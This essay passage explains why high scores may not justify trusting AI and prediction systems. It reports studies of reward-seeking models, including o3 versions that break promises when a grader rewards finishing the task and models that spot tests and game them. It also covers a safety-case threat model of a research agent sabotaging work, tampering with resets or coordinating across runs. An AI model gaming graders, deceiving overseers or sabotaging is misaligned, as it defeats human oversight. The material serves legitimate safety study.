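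Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning unintended behaviour that earns a high reward. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, works out what would earn a high grade and does that, whether or not anyone intended the resulting behaviour. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could pass a set of software tests by writing the expected answers directly into its code. If it refrains because a grader would probably notice, it is seeking reward without hacking it. The boat agent hacked its reward but was not reward-seeking, since it had no concept of a grader.

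A model that refrains for this reason produces the same code as one that just does the task, and earns the same score. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model had learned about its grader, which they call its beliefs, and checked whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

The researchers start with two copies of the same model. They train one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, stating that the grader prefers one programming style and users prefer another. A typical pair is two equally good ways of building a list in Python. The second copy gets documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses the first style. If the first copy uses it in 80% of programs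 and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows its users would produce a gap in the other direction.

Stating the grader's preference in the instructions would have been simpler, but a capable model might not believe it or might realise it was being tested. The opposing preferences matter because, in preliminary experiments, when the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that other parties shared it. A model that adopted the grader's style might therefore have been trying to please its users.

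Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap always favoured the party the model was trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, though the amount varied by task. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed little.

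Programming style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In this task the model has made a promise to a supervisor and can finish its work only by breaking it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other set reversed the two. The model broke its promise at these rates:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
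|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version already broke promises at close to the 87% rate before it had seen any of the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. Even the resulting 9% rate is not wholly reassuring, because the same documents described a leadership that preferred finishing the task, and the model again did what the grader rewards.

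Training in reward hacking also had a large effect. A version of gpt-oss-120b that other people had trained to cheat on tests showed an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. The cheating did not involve the preferences in the documents, so this result makes it more plausible that the method measures a general tendency.

These results come from intermediate versions of one company's model on a limited range of tasks, and the effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning with automatic grading turns a model into a reward-seeker, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3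 result.

### Why more varied training may not help

In the coin game, developers could largely fix the agent by placing the coin randomly in a few training levels, where running to the right no longer earned the reward. The same remedy may fail against reward-seeking. Each new task that developers add comes with a grader, and a model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward earns full reward on every task. Højmark and colleagues conclude that training cannot penalise reward-seeking itself.

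More variety may even make things worse. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

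Suppose a developer can run 100,000 practice attempts. If these are split evenly across 10 kinds of task, the system gets 10,000 attempts at each, which is plenty for learning how each kind works. With 1,000 kinds, it gets only 100 attempts at each. A technique that works for a single kind of task can then help in at most 100 attempts, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward may help in all 100,000.

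*Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, works through a toy model of this competition. Attempts that involve reasoning about reward compete with attempts that rely on task-specific skill, and practice on one task partly carries over to others. In the model, reward-seeking wins if the tasks are varied enough, even from a very low starting level, provided that it gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as task-specific skills do. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does nothing to help a model that also reasons about reward.

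One reader of the post objected that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same could be true of careful reading, or of working out what a user meant. Varied training should favour general strategies, but the argument doesn't show that a model will learn the undesirable ones. The outcome may depend on where training starts. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it tries first. This is another case of underspecification, but here the models with equal scores differ in why they behave well.

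### Would a better score be enough?

Someone who thinks performance is enough can accept all these findings and reply that the systems were scored on the wrong thing. The health algorithm failed because somebody chose the wrong label, and language models give confident guesses when uncertain because their tests reward it. If developers scored systems on what people want, the best-performing system would again be the one to trust.

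If "what people want" covers fairness, honesty and the rest, this is true by definition, much as the best achievable predictor automatically meets Vashistha and Farahi's definition of trustworthiness. In practice developers will only ever have an approximate score, so it matters how good the approximation has to be. Let R(f) be a system's risk on the proxy and W(f) its average loss by the standard people care about. If the two never differ by more than δ, then

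W(system with the lowest R) ≤ lowest possible W + 2δ

The proxy can overstate the chosen system's true score by at most δ and understate the best system's by at most δ, so the chosen system's true score is at most 2δ below the best. If δ is 0.02, that gap is at most 0.04.

The word "never" makes this condition difficult to meet, because R and W have to be close for every system that training might produce, including kinds that nobody has seen yet. In the boat race, points may be a fair measure of skill among players who are trying to finish. But training optimised for points, and it produced a way of playing that earned them without finishing. A developer who compares a score with human judgement on ordinary outputs has estimated δ only for ordinary systems. The harder the developer then optimises the score, the less that estimate may apply.

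Writing down W is a separate problem. Chronic conditions are a better label than cost, but a doctor has to diagnose a condition before anyone can count it, so people who rarely see a doctor will still look healthier than they are. Somebody also has to decide whether extra help should go to the sickest patients or to those who would benefit most, which can't be determined from medical records. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty for a false answer would reflect the harm the answer does, which varies with the application and the user. Their own scheme penalises all errors within a test equally, so a wrong birthday gets the same penalty as a wrong dose of medicine.

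Graders can misapply even a well-specified score. Four of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use language models as graders, and these models may sometimes mark a confident bluff as correct. Human experts are slower and more expensive, and they can also miss errors in work they can't easily check.

Better scoring can still help. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), OpenAI directly rewarded models for good conduct in realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness. The models also improved in areas outside their training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with the small open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the other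 models and that newer models have less room to improve.

Such results are good evidence that scoring more of what people want can move a model's behaviour towards it. They are weaker evidence about why the model behaves better, because tests of truthfulness are graded too, and the model may be truthful in order to score well. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising a reward-seeking model for misbehaving may only teach it which behaviour gets penalised. It would then behave well in settings that resemble the tests, but not necessarily elsewhere.

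This doesn't matter where there is a grader and the score is right, because a model that always does what an ideal grader would reward always does the right thing, whatever its reasons. In use, most outputs have no grader, but they belong to the true input distribution, so W has to cover them. A developer can't reward a model for its conduct on an ungraded task without grading it. The best available substitute is to make graded and ungraded tasks look alike, which becomes harder as models get better at recognising tests. A reward-seeker might still behave well when nobody grades it, for instance by doing what a good grader would have rewarded, a possibility raised in the discussion below *Physics of RL*, but its scores in training don't show whether it will.

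Checking a model's reasons therefore requires a test that keeps the task fixed and varies what the model has learned about its grader. Reading the model's written reasoning is easier but reveals less. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the instructions nor the model's own text had mentioned grading.

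The contrastive method is also limited, because it measures reward-seeking only on the tasks the researchers choose and requires access to the model's training, which an outside buyer rarely has. Models can easily game simpler versions of the test. Højmark and colleagues gave models a choice between pleasing users and pleasing a grader. Some recognised the choice as a test and picked the users, and one explained that graders would reward that choice.

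## Do accurate predictions lead to good decisions?

Suppose a hospital has avoided the problem of a bad proxy target. Its model predicts whether patients will survive, which is what everybody cares about, and its forecasts are as accurate as the records allow. A doctor who has to choose a treatment still needs to know something else, namely how likely the patient is to survive with the treatment and how likely without it. Let Y₁ be the outcome with treatment and Y₀ the outcome without it, where 1 means survival. The effect of treatment on patients with features x is then

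effect(x) = P(Y₁ = 1 | x) − P(Y₀ = 1 | x)

An ordinary prediction model estimates P(Y = 1 | x), the survival rate under whatever treatment doctors have been giving. In general, this is neither the survival rate with treatment nor the rate without it, and it doesn't measure the difference between them. If doctors treated everyone, it equals the rate with treatment, but the records contain no information about the rate without it, so the treatment may account for all or none of a patient's 90% chance of survival.

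Some decisions need only a forecast. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the chance of rain, so anyone who knows that chance can decide whether to take one. Kleinberg and a different group of colleagues argued that many policy problems are like this and gave hip and knee replacements as an example. Recovery from surgery takes months, so an operation is wasted on a patient who will die soon afterwards from other causes. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues reply in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that such problems are rare. Two patients with the same risk of death may gain very different amounts from a new hip, and the forecast doesn't show who would gain more. Similarly, a college may correctly predict that two students will drop out, but tutoring might keep the one who is failing and not the one who is moving to another city.

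### Why asthma seemed to protect against pneumonia

The best-known example of this problem comes from a mid-1990s research project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

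Another model in the project, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, which was very effective. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that gives them a 5% risk accurately describes past patients, but their risk would quadruple if a hospital sent them home because of that prediction.

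Testing on more patients wouldn't reveal the danger, because the asthmatic patients in the test set received intensive care too. Correcting the model would probably lower its test score, since asthma does predict survival in those records. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern in a form they could see and change. They rejected the neural networks because nobody could tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a new model on 9,847 of the project's patients, it again treated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

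In a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) pointed out that the uncorrected model is the right one for a health insurer. An insurer wants to know how patients will fare under the care they normally get, while the hospital plans to change that care. So the same model, with the same accuracy score, can be good for one purpose and dangerous for another.

### How a harmful model can seem to be confirmed

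A hospital that sent asthmatic patients home would at least see the model's forecasts fail, because many more of them would die than it predicted. In other cases the harm makes the forecasts look better. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) worked out when this happens. They call a model harmful for a group of patients if the group's outcomes get worse once treatment follows the model, and self-fulfilling if its AUC is at least as high after the hospital starts using it as it was before.

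Their example is a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so under the new policy they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation than slow-growing ones, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping. More of them die, which seems to confirm the model's prediction, and the gap in survival between patients with fast-growing and slow-growing tumours widens.

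As an invented example of what the centre would measure, suppose it has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with it and 20% without it. The model learns the 60% and 40% survival rates from the records, and the centre treats only patients whose forecast chance of survival is above 50%. The centre later retrains the model on the new records.

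| | Before use | In use | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Actual survival, slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Forecast for fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Actual survival, fast-growing | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Correct yes-or-no predictions | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Average squared loss | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
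| Deaths among 200 patients | 100 | 120 | 120 |

Every measure of performance in the table improves while 20 more people die. This doesn't depend on unusual numbers. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a hospital reserves a treatment for patients with good forecasts, and the treatment makes no group worse off, the model's AUC can't fall. The proof assumes a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. It holds however accurate the model was on old records, so accuracy on those records, even at other hospitals, doesn't show that using the model will help. In their simulations, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC.

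A model's accuracy can also fall because its predictions led to a good decision. Suppose a model labels 100 patients high-risk and 100 low-risk, and without treatment 30 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients would have a heart attack. If a hospital that had treated nobody starts giving the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk, it prevents 15 heart attacks. But the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer together, so the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might then withdraw a policy that was working.

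Calibration behaves differently. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records can stay calibrated in use only if, for every kind of patient, either the treatment policy hasn't changed or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. If using the model changes a group's survival rate, the old forecast no longer matches it. In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would find a forecast of 40% and a survival rate of 20%, which would alert the centre that something had changed. However, a beneficial model can also fail the check, and the check no longer gives this warning once the model has been retrained.

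They conclude that a model which stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions. This holds for the outcome the model predicts, but not necessarily for other outcomes. If the centre used the same forecasts to give radiotherapy only to patients with fast-growing tumours, survival would still be 60% and 40% and the model would stay calibrated, but 100 people would avoid the side effects of a treatment that did not help them. The model is equally accurate under both policies, which differ only in how they use its forecasts to decide who is treated.

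A hospital that follows such a model also stops collecting the evidence that could correct it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a model that excludes patients with less than a 10% chance of survival from ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If the technology improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that this problem remains even when the forecast was right. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, they can't tell that death from one caused by the withdrawal.

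### When the model changes its own data

In medicine and in other fields, predictions can influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that a warning about an epidemic may look wrong afterwards because the authorities acted on it.

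The risk R(f) averages the loss over a fixed mix of inputs and answers. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a distribution D(θ) that depends on θ, the parameters of the model in use. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with each case z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that it would itself produce. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss when all models are judged on the data that it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

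Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, but a lender works equally well. Suppose the lender forecasts a repayment chance of 50% + θ for applicants with steady jobs and 50% − θ for the rest. A higher forecast brings a lower interest rate, which makes repayment easier, so the actual chances are 50% ± (20% + 0.2θ). If θ starts at zero, everyone gets the same forecast, and the two groups repay at rates of 70% and 30%. A model trained on those records has a θ of 20%, which moves the actual rates to 74% and 26%. Repeated retraining on new records raises θ to 24%, then 24.8%, and θ eventually settles at 25%.

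| | Forecasts | Actual repayment | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model (θ = 20%) | 70% and 30% | 74% and 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable model (θ = 25%) | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model (θ = 33%) | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The stable model is calibrated, but the optimal model's forecasts are more extreme than the actual repayment rates. Extreme forecasts push those rates further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict, and this improves accuracy more than the slight errors reduce it. This harms people without steady jobs, who get worse terms and default more often.

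The radiotherapy example is worse, because a developer who succeeded completely in minimising performative risk would choose the model that withholds an effective treatment. As long as the centre treats only patients whose forecast is above 50%, the retrained model is both stable and optimal. Its loss of 0.20 is the lowest any model can reach, because outcomes are easier to predict in a group where 80% die than in one where 60% do.

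This undermines the idea of performing as well as possible on the true input distribution, because if predictions affect outcomes, that distribution doesn't exist until somebody has chosen a model and a rule for acting on its predictions. A random sample of past records represents the world under the previous model or, if there was none, under the doctors' or lender's own judgement.

Developers usually retrain a model when its performance slips. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a stable model that is close to the optimal one, provided that changes in the model affect the data weakly enough and the loss function is suitably curved. When the effect on the data is strong, retraining may never produce a stable model. For example, if drivers avoid any road where an app predicts a jam and crowd onto any road it predicts will be clear, each retrained model will predict the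 opposite of the previous one.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, showed that retraining can also settle when predictions strongly influence outcomes. Suppose the average time people spend watching a video equals its quality plus three times the platform's prediction of that time, because the platform promotes videos that it expects to do well. Ordinary retraining would roughly triple the predictions every round. If the developer adds a penalty on large predictions that divides each new one by seven, they settle at a quarter of each video's quality, so the videos are ranked correctly. But the ranking is only reliable if promotion works equally well for every video. If promotion adds five times the prediction to one video's watch time instead of three, the prediction for that video settles at half its quality, twice the prediction for an equally good rival.

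### Does accuracy make a decision legitimate?

Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base decisions about that person on the prediction. They found 47 examples and examined eight closely, including COMPAS and the health-cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Developers sell such systems as accurate, fair and efficient. The systems appeal partly because they seem to remove politics from policymaking, since the rule that predicts best becomes the policy.

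Wang and colleagues raise seven objections and find at least partial evidence for each in all eight cases. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions, the target is often a poor proxy for the real goal, and the training data rarely match the setting where the system is used. Social outcomes are also hard to predict, errors fall unequally on different groups, people can't easily challenge a decision, and they may game the system. Wang and colleagues argue that a system that exercises power over people must at least deliver what its developers promised. Because these systems generally don't, they conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise.

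Some of these objections would apply even to a very accurate system. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a model of accident risk. Families couldn't plan, because nobody would know when a teenager would qualify, and those who were refused couldn't argue against a score that nobody explained to them. Someone who thinks performance is enough could accept several of the other objections, because poor accuracy and mismatched data are failures of performance. Much of the evidence is circumstantial, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to developers' secrecy.

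Their real-life example is the rationing of Covid-19 vaccines in the United States. A model could have ranked everyone by risk of death. Instead the authorities used broad categories, such as age, and put healthcare workers near the front, partly in recognition of the danger they had faced. A forecast of who will die, however accurate, doesn't account for that reason. The categories were cruder, but people could understand them, argue about them and work out when their turn would come.

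The strength of the argument depends on the stakes and the alternatives. Wang and colleagues see little wrong with an accurate model that decides who gets holiday advertisements, and they accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if nothing better is available. The alternative is often a judge's intuition or a priority list that reflects unstated values. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) therefore want any system to be compared with what an organisation would do without it.

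### Scoring decisions by their effects

Such a comparison needs a score other than accuracy. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, define the value of a strategy g as V(g) = E[Y^g], the average outcome if everyone in a population were cared for under that strategy. The benefit of a model is the value of care with it minus the value of care without it. In the radiotherapy example, survival is 40% with the model and 50% without it, so the benefit is −10 percentage points, which none of the accuracy measures revealed.

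Outcomes "with the model" depend on whether doctors follow its recommendations and whether patients get the treatment their doctors intended. If doctors ignored the model for half the patients with fast-growing tumours, the model would cause 10 extra deaths instead of 20. Knowing how often doctors overrule the model isn't enough to determine its effect, because it also matters which patients they make exceptions for. So V measures a model together with the people and rules around it, and can't be calculated from a test set of past cases.

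The most direct way to estimate how using a model affects patients' outcomes is a trial. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which care-givers have access to the model, then comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other care-givers' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction is easier but less reliable, because other things may have changed at the same time.

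The results collected by Liu, Raji and colleagues are mixed. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. An observational study found that Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out had little or no effect on their success. Accuracy can still matter. A widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients, and such forecasts probably couldn't have helped much.

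Developers can also train a model to estimate the effect of treatment instead of predicting the outcome. For the radiotherapy patients, the correct estimates would be 20 percentage points for fast-growing tumours and zero for slow-growing ones, which would reverse the centre's policy. But the centre couldn't have estimated these effects from its own records alone, because it had treated everyone. It would have needed a trial, evidence from elsewhere or knowledge of how tumours respond to radiation. Where treatment has varied, researchers can compare similar patients who did and didn't receive it, as long as the records include the factors that led doctors to treat some patients and not others.

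*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) suggests that, once a model is in use, developers keep a hold-out group of patients who don't get the treatment it recommends, to preserve data on what happens without that treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight in retraining to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. A hold-out group may deprive some patients of useful care, and reducing the weight of some outcomes leaves less data to learn from. Caruana and colleagues note that randomising care just to collect better data is usually unethical. Randomising is easier to justify when nobody knows whether following the model helps, as is usually the case when the only evidence is an accuracy score.

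Even a system that maximised V would leave the refused teenager with no way to challenge the decision. Estimates of effects may also make no difference in practice. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe a large trial in which a tool recommended the job programme with the best estimated effect for each unemployed person, but caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations.

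## Is a good average enough when one failure can be severe?

Even if we score decisions by their effects on people, we still average the scores, and a system with a good average can cause a disaster. Suppose two systems each make a million decisions and get 0.1% of them wrong. One sorts email, and each of its thousand errors puts a message in the wrong folder, where the owner finds it a day later. The other controls a valve at a chemical plant, where any wrong decision releases toxic gas. The valve controller has a 63% chance of making an error in its first thousand decisions and is practically certain to make one within the million. To have a 99% chance of making no errors in a million decisions, it would need an error rate of about one in a hundred million, which is 100,000 times lower.

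A defender of performance can reply that the plant chose the wrong loss function. If a gas release counts as a loss of 1,000,000 and a misfiled email as a loss of 1, the two systems no longer have the same risk. The definition of risk allows this, and some benchmarks for AI agents already score the severity of failures.

Risk, meaning average loss, is much harder to measure when a rare error can cause a very large loss. Suppose a system makes a minor error, with a loss of 1, in one decision in a thousand, and a disastrous error, with a loss of a million, in one decision in a million. The minor errors add 0.001 to the average loss and the disastrous ones add 1, which is nearly all of the risk. A test on 10,000 randomly chosen cases has only a 1% chance of including a disastrous error. The other 99% of such tests would give an estimate of about 0.001, a thousand times too low, even though the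 test cases come from the true input distribution and have the correct labels.

### When good average performance would be enough

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described conditions under which a good average would be enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't do great harm. If the stakes are low and developers keep retraining the system on the inputs it actually meets, its mistakes do little harm and it learns from them, so only its average performance over a long period matters.

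The airline agent's answers became wrong when the refund policy changed. Suppose it handles 1,000 requests a day, no wrong refund costs more than $50, and the airline retrains it every night on that day's requests with the correct answers. If one night of retraining is enough, the policy change costs the airline at most $50,000, even if nobody foresaw it or tested for it in advance.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, give the formal version. Let ρ be the largest loss that a single decision can cause, k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. If the training objective is perfect, the system's total shortfall compared with an ideal system is at most about

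ρ × k × √T

up to a constant factor. The average shortfall per decision is therefore about ρk/√T, which shrinks as the system makes more decisions. If ρ is $50 and the airline retrains after every ten requests, it is $5 per request after 10,000 requests and 50 cents after a million (ignoring the constant). If a single decision could cost $50 million, it would still be $500,000 per request after a million requests, and the guarantee would be worthless. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind only for simpler models than neural networks, so for modern systems the formula describes what researchers expect from experience.

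The limit on harm is necessary because retraining corrects a mistake only after the system has made it. If one confusing request could lead the agent to delete the booking database, retraining could help prevent a second deletion but would not restore the bookings. The airline also needs retraining because small losses add up. Without it, the agent would keep applying the old policy and could lose $50,000 every day, however well it had scored before the policy changed.

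Retraining also has to keep working. An agent that could switch it off, or tamper with the records it uses, could make a small mistake permanent, so the limit on harm has to cover decisions that affect the training process. The objective has to be right as well. If the airline's grader approves some kinds of wrong refund, retraining will teach the agent to keep making them. Thousands of low-stakes decisions can therefore add up to serious harm without anyone noticing.

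### How a safety case uses the argument

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the data centre.

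The developers train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right, a simulated human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the systems accordingly. The safety case consists of four claims. The first is that training has taught the agent to debate well, and the second is that an agent which debates well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases. The third is that this share stays below a limit ε in use, because the developers keep using debate to grade every answer and action, and keep retraining the agent on the results. The fourth is that an agent with an error rate of ε can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting. The third claim relies on Christiano's assumption of retraining, and the fourth relies on his assumption of low stakes.

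Buhl and colleagues defend the claim about harm by assuming that every error is a bad action that contributes to sabotage, because nobody knows where the judges go wrong. They ask how many bad actions the agent would need for successful sabotage and whether it could take that many in one run. If a run consists of 10,000 actions and the error rate is 0.1%, the agent makes ten errors on average. If errors occur independently, sabotage that takes 30 bad actions has about a one in four million chance of succeeding in such a run, while sabotage that takes only one is almost certain to succeed.

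It matters a great deal whether an agent's errors are independent of one another. An agent that made no errors in 99 runs and 1,000 in the hundredth would have the same average error rate as one that made ten in every run, but it would make enough errors for sabotage in one run out of every hundred. Buhl and colleagues also warn that their calculation fails if the agent can spread a plan over several runs. Resetting the data centre is meant to prevent this, though they note that the agent might interfere with the reset. It might also coordinate with its other runs without communicating, since they all use the same underlying system.

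In a high-stakes setting, a few errors can by definition cause unacceptable harm, so the claim about harm fails. The claim that the error rate stays low in use also fails, because the developers can't wait for errors and then retrain. They would need a guarantee in advance that the agent will behave well on unfamiliar inputs and isn't behaving well only because it is in training. Buhl and colleagues think the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

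They suggest grading many candidate actions before the agent carries one out, which would catch some errors. They also hope human judges are less likely to miss more severe errors. Neither idea is a full solution, and they say their argument isn't strong with current techniques, even when stakes are low. One gap is that nobody knows how to make sure an agent hasn't avoided certain strategies during training to keep training from reinforcing them.

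The stakes depend on the setting as well as the system. The same agent, with the same score, would become high-stakes if the company connected it to the internet and stopped resetting its data centre. So the low-stakes argument shows that good average performance can be enough, but only after somebody has limited what the system can do. These limits require separate safety work and can make the system less useful.

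### What a run of successful tests shows

When stakes are high, developers would like to know the failure rate before they release a system. Suppose they run n tests and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. It equals 5% when pn is about 3. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about

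3/n

After 1,000 successful tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, because a higher rate would have been more than 95% likely to produce at least one failure. After a million successful tests, the limit is three in a million. The true rate may be far below the limit, but the tests can't show that it is. The plant would need 300 million successful tests to show that the valve controller's error rate is below one in a hundred million.

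The rule applies only if the test cases come from the true input distribution and the system stays the same. It also does not protect against attackers, who can search for the one input in a million that makes the system fail.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post on AI safety, estimates how likely a system is to fail in later use after passing its tests. It assumes that all failure rates were equally likely before testing. After n successful tests, the chance of at least one failure in m later uses is then m/(n + m + 1). With a million tests and a million uses, the chance is 50%. To reduce it to 1%, developers would need 99 times as many tests as uses, which is infeasible for a product that people use a billion times.

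The guarantee is much stronger if people can tolerate a few failures. On the same assumptions, with a million tests and a million uses, the chance of ten or more failures is about 0.1%. So a test that gives useful reassurance about the email sorter may give very little about the valve controller, even if both did equally well on it.

### How far must a driverless car drive?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile, a developer would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

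This is the most favourable case. If one person died during the test, the developer would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to estimate the death rate to within 20%. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. A safer car would need even more miles, because deaths would be rarer.

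Less severe failures are much easier to measure. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would show that driverless cars do no worse. A car's injury rate may therefore be well established long before anybody knows its death rate.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety before release, and that developers also need other methods. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), from RAND, the research organisation that published their study, adds that measuring driverless cars' safety accurately may be impossible until many of them are on the road, which would make the public part of the test.

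### Waymo's record and California's freeway ban

Ten years later, one company has almost exactly the required mileage. By June 2026, cars operated by Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
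| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The first row amounts to 841 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The comparison counts every crash, regardless of fault, and adjusts for the parts of each city where the cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that go unreported to the police.

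The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research group, found a similar improvement in earlier data. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The institute called the results encouraging, but said the national system for collecting crash data wasn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

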